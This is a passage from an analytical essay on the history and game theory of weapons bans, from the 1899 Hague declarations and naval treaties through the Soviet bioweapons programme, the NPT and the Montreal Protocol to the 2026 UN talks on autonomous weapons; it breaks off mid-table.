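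*Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* banned only projectiles "the sole object of which" was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gas. A government could argue that the ban did not cover a shell that also scattered metal fragments. The declaration did not cover gas released on the ground or stop governments from making and storing gas. It also stopped applying in a war if a state outside the declaration joined.

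French troops threw tear-gas grenades in August 1914, to no effect. Germany fired 3,000 projectiles filled with an irritant at British troops that October and 18,000 tear-gas shells at Russian positions the following January, but these also failed. On 22 April 1915, at Ypres in Belgium, German soldiers opened 5,730 canisters of chlorine by hand and let the wind carry the gas. It killed or injured 6,000 French troops. When Britain and France protested, Germany replied that the 1899 Hague Declaration on asphyxiating gases covered only projectiles. Britain released chlorine a few months later, and before long both sides were firing gas shells.

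The loophole for gas canisters made little difference. As Scharre and Lamberth point out, Germany had already fired gas projectiles twice before it used canisters. The wording gave Germany an excuse, but both sides would probably have used gas even under a better-drafted rule.

Nobody knew in 1915 how useful gas would be. The armies were stuck in trenches and desperate to end the stalemate. Germany also feared that France would use gas first, a fear that false reports in American newspapers about a French gas shell may have strengthened. Gas went on to kill about 90,000 people, less than 1 percent of the war's dead, and had little effect on the outcome. The armies therefore abandoned the ban for an advantage that they expected but mostly didn't get. This fits Dafoe's point that governments act on imagined defeats as well as real ones. It fits Vinge's claim less well, because the ban gave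 no outsider a lead, and there is no sign that it made anyone more eager for gas. Each side's suspicion of the other mattered more, as in a trust dilemma.

The balloon declaration ran for only five years, because the delegates were unsure what the new craft would be able to do. A second conference renewed it in 1907, but Germany and France did not sign, and the partial ban failed to restrain states outside it. A month into the First World War, a German airship bombed Liège and killed nine civilians. Germany later made 51 airship raids and 27 aeroplane raids on Britain, which killed about 1,400 people and achieved little militarily.

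The 1907 conference also forbade the bombardment of undefended towns "by whatever means". That rule failed because the delegates assumed a town was either defended or open, but early air defences were so weak that almost every city was open to bombers, even if it had guns. When Germany bombed Warsaw in 1939, it argued that the city had defences and was therefore a lawful target.

### The Washington Naval Treaty and the cruiser race

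The naval treaty of February 1922 is the clearest case of states keeping a limit while their rivalry moved elsewhere. The victors of the First World War wanted to avoid an expensive race in capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). The treaty text, in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), set ceilings on these ships.

| | Capital ships, tons | Aircraft carriers, tons |
| --- | --- | --- |
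| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The capital-ship ratio was 5 to 5 to 3 for the three largest navies and about 1.67 each for France and Italy, although histories often give the last figure as 1.75.

The parties abandoned their capital-ship building programmes and agreed to scrap every capital ship that the treaty did not list by name. Within six months of the treaty taking effect, a navy had to make its surplus ships useless for war by removing equipment including the guns, ammunition and fire-control instruments. It then had another year to sink them or break them up, though each country could convert one into a target instead. The treaty had no inspection clause, but foreign spies could count the battleships.

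The treaty limited the size of other warships but not their number. No cruiser could exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns larger than 8 inches. According to Wikipedia's article on the *Washington Naval Treaty*, no navy was then willing to build a cruiser below the maximum size, and navies competed to build ships of exactly that size. A navy that built a 7,000-ton cruiser risked meeting a 10,000-ton one at sea, and no rule prevented it from building the larger ship.

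This is the best evidence among these cases that a treaty can stimulate weapons building, although it stimulated the building of cruisers, which the treaty permitted as a substitute, rather than the capital ships it limited. How much cruiser building the treaty added is uncertain, because navies with long trade routes wanted cruisers anyway and might have built larger ones without a size limit. A navy would have had to build 52 cruisers of the maximum size to match the capital-ship tonnage that the treaty allowed the United States. Countries that shift their rivalry to a smaller weapon can still all spend less than before.

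The naval powers tried to extend the limits to more kinds of ship. A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed, but a treaty signed in London in 1930 allowed the United States and Britain 150,000 tons of destroyers each, Japan 105,500, and all three an equal tonnage of submarines. EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty* explains that the treaty also capped each destroyer at 1,850 tons so that nobody could build a larger ship and call it a destroyer. The three countries disagreed most about cruisers. France and Italy stayed out of the tonnage limits, so the rules covered fewer countries than before.

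Japan had good reasons to accept a limit of 60 percent of the American tonnage in 1922. Its chief delegate, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that the United States would have to shrink its own fleet in return, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. The treaty also stopped the United States and Britain from building new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. Without a treaty, Japan would have faced a naval race against a much richer country. However, American codebreakers had read the Japanese delegation's telegrams and knew the worst terms it would accept.

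Later Japanese governments resented the ratio. An older version of the same Wikipedia article, *Washington Naval Treaty*, records that Japan gave formal notice on 29 December 1934 and that the treaty ended two years later. Because Japan followed the exit procedure, the other parties had two years' warning, which is a long time to respond to weapons that take years to build. Britain, France and the United States agreed on new limits among themselves in 1936, with a clause that would raise the limits if Japan stayed out.

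Japan left the treaty because its leaders had stopped believing a limited navy was good enough, not because a country outside the treaty had overtaken it or a party was secretly building battleships. The limits still lasted about 14 years, and under them five rivals held back from building more of the most powerful warships of their day.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. The Soviet Union helped draft it, signed it, and violated it from the day it took effect. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that states will obey a ban simply because they signed it.

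The United States gave up its biological weapons programme in 1969, before any treaty, and Britain then proposed a ban for all countries. Soviet negotiators opposed the idea until 1971. The text they then agreed with the Americans left out the British draft's on-site verification and its ban on research, according to Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. Leitenberg, an arms control scholar, wrote the standard history of the Soviet programme with Raymond Zilinskas.

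People often describe the Soviet expansion as something that followed the signing. The dates show a different order.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 1928 | The Soviet Union starts its programme |
| November 1969 | The United States renounces biological weapons |
| Mid-1971 | American agencies stop feeding Moscow false reports of a secret US programme |
| End of 1971 | The Soviet Central Committee approves a massive expansion |
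| April 1972 | States sign the convention |
| March 1975 | The convention takes effect |
| October 1989 | The director of a Soviet weapons institute defects to Britain |
| 1992 | President Yeltsin admits that the programme existed |

The signing cannot have caused the decision to expand, which came earlier. The American renunciation of 1969 could have, if Soviet leaders thought that the United States had stopped competing or that it was lying.

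The Soviets had some reason to think the United States was lying when it renounced offensive biological weapons. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army ran a deception campaign about American chemical and biological research. After the renunciation, a double agent told Moscow that the offensive work was continuing in secret. The White House and the CIA learned of these messages only in early 1971. Leitenberg and Zilinskas thought the stories might have led the Soviets to greatly expand one part of their programme, according to *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012). *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of their book by the Federation of American Scientists, says more cautiously that the campaign may have reinforced a belief the Soviets already held.

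By 2014, interviews with former Soviet officials and weapons scientists had led Leitenberg to conclude that the deception did not affect the decision to violate the convention. He also noted that the deception never appears in Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992, but papers written at least fifteen years later are weak evidence of what leaders believed in 1971.

Even if Soviet generals sincerely believed that the United States was still running a programme, that would not show that the ban stimulated their own. Without a ban, the United States would probably have kept an open programme, and the generals would have had at least as much reason to match it. A false belief that a rival is still working can remove the reassurance its renunciation would otherwise give, but it provides no clear reason to work harder than before.

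A lack of competition more likely stimulated the Soviet biological weapons program. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, argues that the General Staff valued weapons that its enemies did not know about and could not defend against. Biological weapons would have become more attractive on those grounds if the main rival had really stopped developing them. However, the military archives are still closed, and Zilinskas reconstructs the generals' reasoning from defectors, memoirs and general studies of Soviet planning.

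His evidence about the scientists is stronger. Official dogma had suppressed genetics for decades, and by 1970 Soviet biologists were far behind those in the West. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist with access to the leadership, wanted money for the new techniques of genetic engineering. Former colleagues say he remarked that the Central Committee would never fund medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". He may never have said this, but most of the former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed thought Ovchinnikov had done more than anyone to win that support. His ally was General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme, which some defence ministry officers considered useless.

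Both men could warn that the Americans were ahead, and Soviet military intelligence often exaggerated American strength in ways that helped secure funding. Competition therefore mattered, but partly as an argument for people with other aims, which they would have had without a renunciation or a treaty. Most likely, the programme was going to grow anyway and the ban failed to stop it, while the prospect of a secret monopoly gave it some extra encouragement.

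Secrecy made the violation possible. Forty to fifty facilities took part, many of them under civilian ministries. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* notes that outsiders learned the programme's full extent only from the defections of 1989 and 1992. By the first defection, the convention had been in force for more than 14 years. In the repeated game described earlier, where cheating yields 5, a state that expects its cheating to stay hidden for 14 years will comply only if its discount factor is at least 0.95. That corresponds to an interest rate of about 5 percent, compared with 19 percent when detection takes four years.

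Detection didn't bring compliance either. American and British leaders and officials pressed Moscow about the programme as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991, and Mikhail Gorbachev denied that it existed. Soviet papers obtained by the National Security Archive show that his foreign and defence ministers discussed the concealment. Russia agreed in September 1992 to open its military laboratories to visits, but talks on arranging them ended in 1996 without access.

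The United States did not restart its own biological weapons programme once it knew about the Soviet one, which suggests that these weapons did not offer the compelling advantage Vinge had in mind. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, from the University of Maryland's centre for security studies (CISSM), describes the Soviet effort as costing billions of roubles and adding nothing to the country's security. A secret weapon can't deter an enemy who doesn't know about it, and the Soviet Union already had nuclear weapons for deterrence. The case is strong evidence that a state can cheat on an unverified ban for years, but it provides little evidence that the state benefits from cheating.

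### Open exits since 2025

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty outlaws anti-personnel mines that the victim sets off. It had 166 parties in 2025, but Russia never joined. On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving because of growing threats from Russia and Belarus, as Liang (2025) reported in *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*. Finland followed in April. The three Baltic states completed their withdrawal that December, Finland's took effect on 10 January 2026, and Poland's six-month notice period ended in February. No humanitarian disarmament treaty had lost so many members before, according to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026). Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to manufacture mines.

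The five European governments that withdrew from the Mine Ban Treaty wanted every available means of slowing an invasion, but how much mines would help is disputed. At the treaty's annual meeting in December 2025, some delegations accepted the security concerns, while others denied that mines' military value could outweigh the harm. In *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025), Human Rights Watch called the treaty effective and warned of the long-term risk to civilians.

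The governments announced their withdrawals, so nobody needed to detect cheating. Russia had mines before the treaty existed, so the ban did not give it a new technology. Its neighbours withdrew because they reassessed the danger after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Mines mostly help the defender, and the five countries wanted them as a defence against an army. A Russian promise to give up mines would therefore have done little to keep them in the treaty. Game-theory models in which both sides choose whether to hold the same weapon describe this case poorly.

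The treaty's exit rule may have hastened the departures. A state at war cannot withdraw, a restriction meant to keep the ban in force when the temptation to break it is greatest. When Ukraine, a party to the treaty, announced in July 2025 that it was suspending it, the other parties replied that the text does not allow suspension. A government that expects to want mines in a war therefore has to leave while it is still at peace.

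Lithuania had already left the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans weapons that scatter many small bombs over a wide area. Its withdrawal, the first from that treaty, took effect on 6 March 2025. The circumstances were much the same. The weapon was useful against massed troops, members could leave with six months' notice, and a dangerous neighbour had never joined.

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each, rather than banning the weapons. It expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two countries with no agreed limit on their long-range nuclear arms for the first time in decades. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. When those six months ended, the Russian newspaper Kommersant, in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*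 (2026), reported that there was no dialogue. Moscow had offered to keep the main limits in place, while Washington wanted a better agreement that included China.

This is the recent case closest to Vinge's "someone else", because a limit on two countries looks less attractive to one of them when a third is free to build. But China was free to build the whole time the treaty was in force, and both the United States and Russia kept far larger arsenals than China's. It is hard to tell how much of the American position reflected fear of China and how much was bargaining.

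Cheating had also become harder to detect before the treaty ended. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Satellites can count silos and submarines, but not the warheads inside a missile. Both countries have missiles that can carry more warheads than they do now, so either could deploy more warheads fairly quickly without building new missiles.

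Neither side's public statements show that a race has begun. In July 2026 Russia's envoy in Geneva accused Washington of preparing to use this spare capacity, but he acknowledged that it had not announced any increase in warheads (Mamrov, 2026, *Гатилов*, in the Russian state news site Vesti). In late September the Kremlin complained that negotiations should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). In November the presidents of Russia, China and the United States met in Shenzhen and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, but they did not set a limit (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, in the Russian state outlet Sputnik). The expiry removed a restraint, but it is too early to say whether competition will follow.

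### Why failures are easier to remember

The most famous failed ban dates from 1139, when Pope Innocent II forbade the use of crossbows against Christians. Within a few decades, armies across Europe were full of crossbowmen. Scharre and Lamberth note that people often treat the crossbow ban as the model of a futile weapons ban. Successful bans seldom produce such memorable stories, because a weapon that nobody builds is never used in battle.

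The cases in this section were chosen because the bans went wrong, so they can't show how often bans fail. They can show that signing a ban isn't enough to make it work, and how particular bans broke down. Selective memory can distort the record badly in the same way. Suppose that states adopt twenty bans and ten of them hold. If people remember nine of the failures but only three of the successes, three quarters of the bans they remember will have failed, although only half of the twenty did.

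The three declarations of 1899 are a slightly fairer sample because the delegates chose the weapons before anyone knew how the bans would turn out. Two of the three failed within months of the outbreak of war. The third, on expanding bullets, has largely held for more than a century. These bullets flatten inside the body and stop a person more reliably than ordinary ones, which is why police forces use them. Three cases are a tiny sample, but the surviving ban helps test explanations of the failures. For example, the declaration on expanding bullets had no inspections either, so the lack of inspections alone may not explain why the gas ban failed.

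## Historical prohibitions that lasted, and whether the treaty was the cause

The ban on expanding bullets may have lasted because it restrained armies, or because ordinary bullets served them almost as well. Every lasting ban raises the same doubt. A lasting ban is evidence against Vinge's argument only if some party had a strong reason to break the ban, and it is evidence for treaties only if the treaty changed what that party did.

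### Lasers that blind

In October 1995, at a conference in Vienna, states added a protocol on blinding lasers to an older treaty on inhumane weapons. It bans using or transferring laser weapons designed to permanently blind the unaided eye, but not researching or producing them. Armies kept lasers that measure distances, guide bombs, dazzle people temporarily, or damage cameras and gunsights. Vaynman and Volpe note that armies also use lasers for communication. The protocol doesn't prohibit permanent blinding that is an accidental result of a permitted use.

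The states acted before any army had deployed blinding lasers widely. The US Army cancelled a rifle-mounted laser that same month, while a Chinese state company was advertising a portable one for injuring soldiers' eyes. These were the conditions for displacement, yet China joined the protocol in 1998, and no army seems to have adopted the weapon on a large scale. Scharre and Lamberth judge that the ban has worked remarkably well so far.

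Armies may not have given up much by accepting the ban on blinding lasers. A soldier who can aim a laser at an enemy's eyes can usually shoot him instead, and states kept lasers that can disable the optical sights of tanks and aircraft. Banning the weapon early helped, since no factory or regiment depended on it yet. But timing can't fully explain why the ban lasted, because the 1899 ban on bombing from balloons also came early and failed.

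### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, forbids states to develop, make, store or use chemical weapons and requires them to give up any they have already built. Unlike the biological convention, it provides for inspectors. It had 193 parties in December 2025, according to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2026). The OPCW, which runs the inspections, finished overseeing the destruction of all declared stockpiles in 2023. These came to more than 72,000 tonnes, most of it Russian and American.

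Russia and the United States, which held the largest chemical weapons stockpiles, both missed the final 2012 deadline for destroying them, Russia by five years and the United States by eleven. Neither country was hiding its declared stockpile, but destroying nerve agents safely is expensive, and Americans who lived near the depots objected to incinerators.

Syria is a much more serious case. It joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. By 2016 inspectors thought they had verified that its programme had ended. SIPRI reports that later investigations proved Syria had broken the convention and used chemical weapons several times since 2014. Other members tried for a decade to bring it into compliance and failed. In 2025 a new Syrian government promised to help dismantle what was left of the programme.

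Allegations of violations have continued elsewhere. In 2025 OPCW experts confirmed that a riot control agent was present on battlefields in Ukraine, and several states asked Russia to explain. The convention allows police to use such agents but forbids armies to use them as a method of warfare. States also asked for clarification about alleged chemical attacks in Sudan.

A sceptic can argue that the convention lasted because modern armies had little use for chemical weapons. Trained troops carry masks and protective suits, the wind can blow gas back at the attacker, and a guided explosive usually does more damage for the same effort. The governments that did use gas on a large scale in recent decades mostly used it against people without good protection. Iraq attacked Iranian soldiers and the Kurdish town of Halabja in the 1980s, and Syria attacked rebel-held neighbourhoods.

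The argument explains much of the pattern, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that chemical weapons were worthless. The superpowers kept tens of thousands of tonnes of them throughout the Cold War. When the US Congress ordered the army to destroy its older chemical weapons in 1985, it also approved new ones to replace them.

### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were a profitable industrial product with no military purpose. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, but CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 first required industrial countries to halve their consumption, and later amendments required them to stop almost entirely by 1996, while developing countries had until 2010. Every member of the United Nations has joined the protocol.

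A country that cut its CFC use on its own would have borne the whole cost while sharing the benefit with everyone, and its competitors could have taken over its production. The protocol therefore bars members from buying CFCs from non-members or selling CFCs to them, and it also restricts trade with non-members in some products that contain CFCs.

In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett explains how such a rule can reverse the incentive to stay outside. Suppose there are 11 countries. Joining leaves a country worse off by 4, after counting the benefit it gets from its own cuts. Each member's cuts are worth 1 to every other country, member or not. Being able to trade the affected goods with another country is also worth 1. The table shows what one country gets.

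| Other members | Join, free trade | Stay out, free trade | Join, trade rule | Stay out, trade rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 6 | 10 | −4 | 10 |
| 5 | 11 | 15 | 6 | 10 |
| 7 | 13 | 17 | 10 | 10 |
| 8 | 14 | 18 | 12 | 10 |
| 10 | 16 | 20 | 16 | 10 |

With free trade, a country's payoff is always 4 higher if it stays out, so nobody joins and everyone gets 10, although all would get 16 if all joined. This is a prisoner's dilemma with 11 players. Under the trade rule, members and non-members do not trade with each other, so joining is better once more than seven others have joined. Universal membership and no membership are then both equilibria, as in the trust dilemma.

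A treaty that restricts trade with non-members needs enough members at the start. The Montreal Protocol took effect only after at least 11 states, together accounting for at least two thirds of world consumption, had ratified it, so early joiners did not risk being almost alone. Barrett also stresses that members must be willing to carry out the threat to cut off outsiders. The protocol's members were willing because doing so stopped production from moving abroad.

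Financial aid and substitute chemicals made it cheaper for countries to join the Montreal Protocol. From 1990, a fund paid for by industrial countries helped poorer ones convert their factories, and China and India joined soon afterwards. DuPont, the largest CFC manufacturer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, and expected to sell the replacements. Some of those replacements were powerful greenhouse gases, and states agreed in 2016 to reduce them too.

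Several governments would have cut CFCs without a treaty. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the controls would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits of $3,575 billion, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the United States had acted alone, it would still have gained $1,373 billion. *The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good* (Murdoch and Sandler, 1997) found that the cuts countries made in the late 1980s largely fitted what each would have done voluntarily. These findings make the treaty a weaker explanation for the early cuts by rich countries, but they are much less relevant to the later phase-out in poorer countries, where the trade rule and the fund mattered more.

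The ban has also survived cheating. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising for several years, and they traced much of the increase to eastern China. Air samples from distant monitoring stations exposed the violation without factory inspections, and emissions fell sharply after the discovery.

Barrett's mechanism works less well for weapons. A company that makes a banned refrigerant needs customers, so a boycott by nearly every country removes most of its reason to continue. But a state may want a banned weapon only for its own use, and the weapon may become more valuable as other states give it up. The Chemical Weapons Convention also restricts trade with countries that haven't joined, which makes staying out more expensive but can't remove a military advantage.

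### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons do give a compelling military advantage, yet only nine states have them today, which is harder to reconcile with Vinge's claim. In March 1963, when there were four, Kennedy (1963) said in *The President's News Conference* that he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. According to New Paradigms Forum's *Evaluating the NPT*, most observers in 1961 also expected the number to rise steeply.

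Kennedy gave his figures while arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, as a warning of what might happen "unless we are successful". Because he meant them to win support, the gap between his figures and the actual ones doesn't measure what any treaty achieved.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, or NPT, took effect in 1970. It lets the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon by 1967 keep their arsenals but commits them to pursue disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons in return for help with civilian nuclear power. Argentina called this "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *THE NPT AT 50*. The treaty has done little about existing arsenals. SIPRI reports that all nine nuclear states continued to strengthen theirs in 2025.

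Five states already had this technology, so the treaty can't be used to test Vinge's prediction about who gets a technology first. It does show whether states will forgo a weapon that their rivals possess, and all but a few have.

| State | Position under the treaty | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| India, Israel, Pakistan | Never joined | Built nuclear weapons |
| South Africa | Joined in 1991 | Built six weapons and dismantled them before joining |
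| North Korea | Joined in 1985, announced its exit in 2003 | Tested a weapon in 2006 |
| Iraq | Member | Secret programme, exposed after the 1991 war |
| Libya | Member | Secret programme, given up in 2003 |
| Syria | Member | Israel bombed a suspected reactor in 2007 |
| Iran | Member | Secret work, exposed from 2002 onwards |

Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty declare their nuclear material, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) measure it and watch the plants that handle it. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) explains that inspectors concentrate on uranium and plutonium because getting the right material is the hardest step in making a bomb, and because both metals are rare and give off radiation. The original system checked what states declared, and it repeatedly missed undeclared material and activities.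 *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an essay from the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that Iraq may have been less than a year from a nuclear test in 1991.

The IAEA then also began to search for undeclared sites, and a 1997 protocol gave inspectors wider access in states that accept it. Baker finds no known major failure where this stronger inspection system applies. Even the weaker system partly succeeded, since every secret programme it missed was discovered or abandoned before producing a weapon.

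A state that trusts a nuclear-armed ally to defend it has less need for its own bomb. NATO (2026) describes this protection as a key contribution to preventing proliferation, but NATO has an interest in saying so, and Britain and France both built weapons while they were members. Protection also gives the protector leverage. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which depended on it for their defence, to stop their weapons work. These allies still had some of the benefits of nuclear weapons, because they kept a share of American protection.

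In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporting countries responded by agreeing on common controls on nuclear exports. The controls slowed buyers down but didn't stop them all. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan ran a smuggling network that sold enrichment equipment to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

### Did the treaties change behaviour?

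In *On Compliance* (1993), the legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argue that states generally mean to keep their treaties. Governments negotiate terms that suit them, feel obliged to honour them, and save effort by following a settled rule instead of recalculating their interests each time. When they fall short, it is usually because of vague wording, a lack of money or skill, or the time that large changes take. Chayes and Chayes therefore prefer clarification, openness and practical help to punishment. The American delay in destroying chemical weapons fits their account of noncompliance well.

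Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) reply in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* that a high rate of compliance may mean only that a treaty required little. They measure an agreement's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A treaty banning something no state would do anyway would have perfect compliance but no depth. In a deep agreement, each party gives up more and so has more to gain by cheating. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom therefore expect such an agreement to hold only if the penalty for cheating is large enough to cancel that gain.

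Both views predict that most states will comply most of the time, so compliance rates can't separate them. The violations are more informative.

| | Chayes and Chayes expect | Downs and colleagues expect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who breaks the rules | States that lack means or read vague terms differently | Capable states with much to gain |
| What ends a violation | Explanation, help or more time | Punishment or a credible threat |
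| What a demanding treaty needs | Good management | Strong enforcement |

The five members that ran secret nuclear programmes mostly match the right-hand column. They hid their work, which a government confused by the treaty's wording would have no reason to do, and some of them spent heavily on it. War and sanctions ended Iraq's programme, and an air strike destroyed Syria's reactor. Libya gave up its programme after years of sanctions. North Korea left the treaty and kept its weapons. Chayes and Chayes could fairly answer that five members are few among the more than 180 that the treaty bars from having nuclear weapons.

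It is harder to establish how much the treaty required of the others. Suppose that 80 of 100 countries have no interest in nuclear weapons and 20 want them. All 80 join a treaty, along with four of the 20. If the treaty has no effect and half of the countries that want the bomb start a programme, eight of the 16 countries outside the treaty will do so (50 percent), compared with two of the 84 inside it (about 2 percent). The treaty would look extremely effective, but the difference would come entirely from which countries joined.

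Some evidence suggests this kind of selection occurs. *Legalizing Nuclear Abandonment*, by Fuhrmann and Li, studied the 109 states that could join regional treaties creating nuclear-weapon-free zones. States with military conflicts or nuclear-related resources, and so with more reason or ability to seek a bomb, were less likely to ratify.

Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016), reviewed in CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, made the most careful attempt to correct for selection into the NPT. They estimated each country's chance of joining in each year, then compared members with non-members whose estimated chances were similar. The estimated yearly chance of pursuing nuclear weapons was 1.14 percent for members, about a sixth of the 6.65 percent for non-members.

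Fuhrmann and Lupu's comparison can't include what governments conceal, and a government that secretly wants a bomb has a strong incentive to look like one that doesn't. But they calculated that a hidden factor would need to be quite large to reverse their result. Earlier work was less favourable to the treaty. Of the 13 statistical studies that CSIS lists, six linked membership to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant link. Researchers also disagree about when secret programmes began and ended, and because there are so few cases, moving one or two dates can change a finding.

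Countries have not always given up nuclear weapons work because they joined the NPT. Argentina and Brazil wound down their nuclear rivalry and began inspecting each other's plants in 1991, several years before either joined, so membership can't have caused that decision. South Korea made a deep commitment by ratifying the treaty in 1975, but it continued weapons work until American pressure stopped it.

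This evidence favours Downs and colleagues on the difficult cases. Most members probably gave up little they wanted, while those strongly tempted complied when someone threatened them with a serious loss. But enforcement depends on information, and the treaty helped supply it. CSIS's main argument for the NPT is that inspections made secret programmes easier to find, so other governments knew when to apply sanctions or force. Without inspections, the same governments might have threatened the wrong country or acted too late.

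To test Downs and colleagues' view fairly, we have to estimate a treaty's depth before knowing whether states complied, and the same is true of the size of a technology's advantage. For nuclear weapons, the closest thing to such an estimate is the forecasts of the early 1960s, which suggest that people at the time expected many states to be tempted to acquire them. The forecasters may have confused the ability to build a bomb with the wish to have one.

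Iran is testing the NPT again. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, and Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports further strikes in the war that began on 28 February 2026. Iran has not let inspectors back into the sites bombed in 2025 (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). In May the NPT review conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, attribute the failure largely to a dispute between Iran and the United States. On 23 November Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Fars* (2026) quoted the head of the Iranian parliament's security committee as saying that parliament could quickly pass a law to leave the treaty once Iran's leaders decided to.

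Other governments can draw opposite lessons from this. Iran stayed in the treaty and nuclear-armed states bombed it, while North Korea left, built weapons and has not suffered a similar attack. But the strikes also show that a suspected programme can bring a severe penalty. Downs and colleagues think a deep agreement needs penalties, but this one also ended the continuous monitoring that had shown other governments what Iran was doing.

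## Negotiations on autonomous weapons, 2013 to 2026

An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention, according to UN guidance cited by the legal news service Jurist. Governments have discussed limits on these weapons since 2013 but have not agreed on any binding rules. The talks are a current test of the first way a ban can fail, which is that states never agree to it. They also concern military automation directly, while the cases of battleships and poison gas are only analogies.

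### A convention that needs everyone's consent

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which states adopted in 1980 to restrict weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. Løvold (2026) explains in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that the convention is a framework and that its rules are in five protocols, each about one category of weapon. One bans blinding lasers. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, so his accounts of the talks are detailed but partisan.

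The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol, the start of negotiations or even a meeting's agenda. If each of 128 governments independently had a 99 percent chance of accepting a proposal, all of them would accept it only 28 percent of the time. The real odds are better because governments follow their allies and seldom want to object alone, but a proposal still can't go further than the most reluctant party will accept. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), the Guardian noted that the convention had produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. The convention did gain a protocol in 2003, but it deals with clearing up unexploded munitions after a war.

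In November 2013 the parties agreed to hold an informal meeting on autonomous weapons the following year. They set up a group of government experts in 2016 and endorsed eleven nonbinding guiding principles in 2019. At a review conference in 2021, they failed to agree to start negotiations. In 2023 they gave the experts until 2026 to draft elements of a possible instrument, without settling whether it would be a treaty.

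The experts finished on 5 September 2026. Most countries supported the draft, but the United States and Russia proposed late changes and deletions (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). According to a Washington Post account relayed by China's state news agency Xinhua (谭, 2026, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*), American and Russian diplomats pushed through the deletion of three safeguards in a closed session on the last day. These required that the weapons work predictably and reliably, that their users consider ethics, and that a human review the targets an AI system had picked before an attack. Each of the two countries brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations couldn't keep up with the edits. Human Rights Watch still considered the remaining text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty (*UN Talks on Killer Robots ends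 with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026).

### The November 2026 conference

In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed holding 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and having a draft protocol ready that year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, suggested a slower schedule of 15 days in 2027 and 15 in 2028 (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

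The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates continued informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces the concessions made by supporters of the main proposal.

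| Time | What the conference would ask states to do |
| --- | --- |
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
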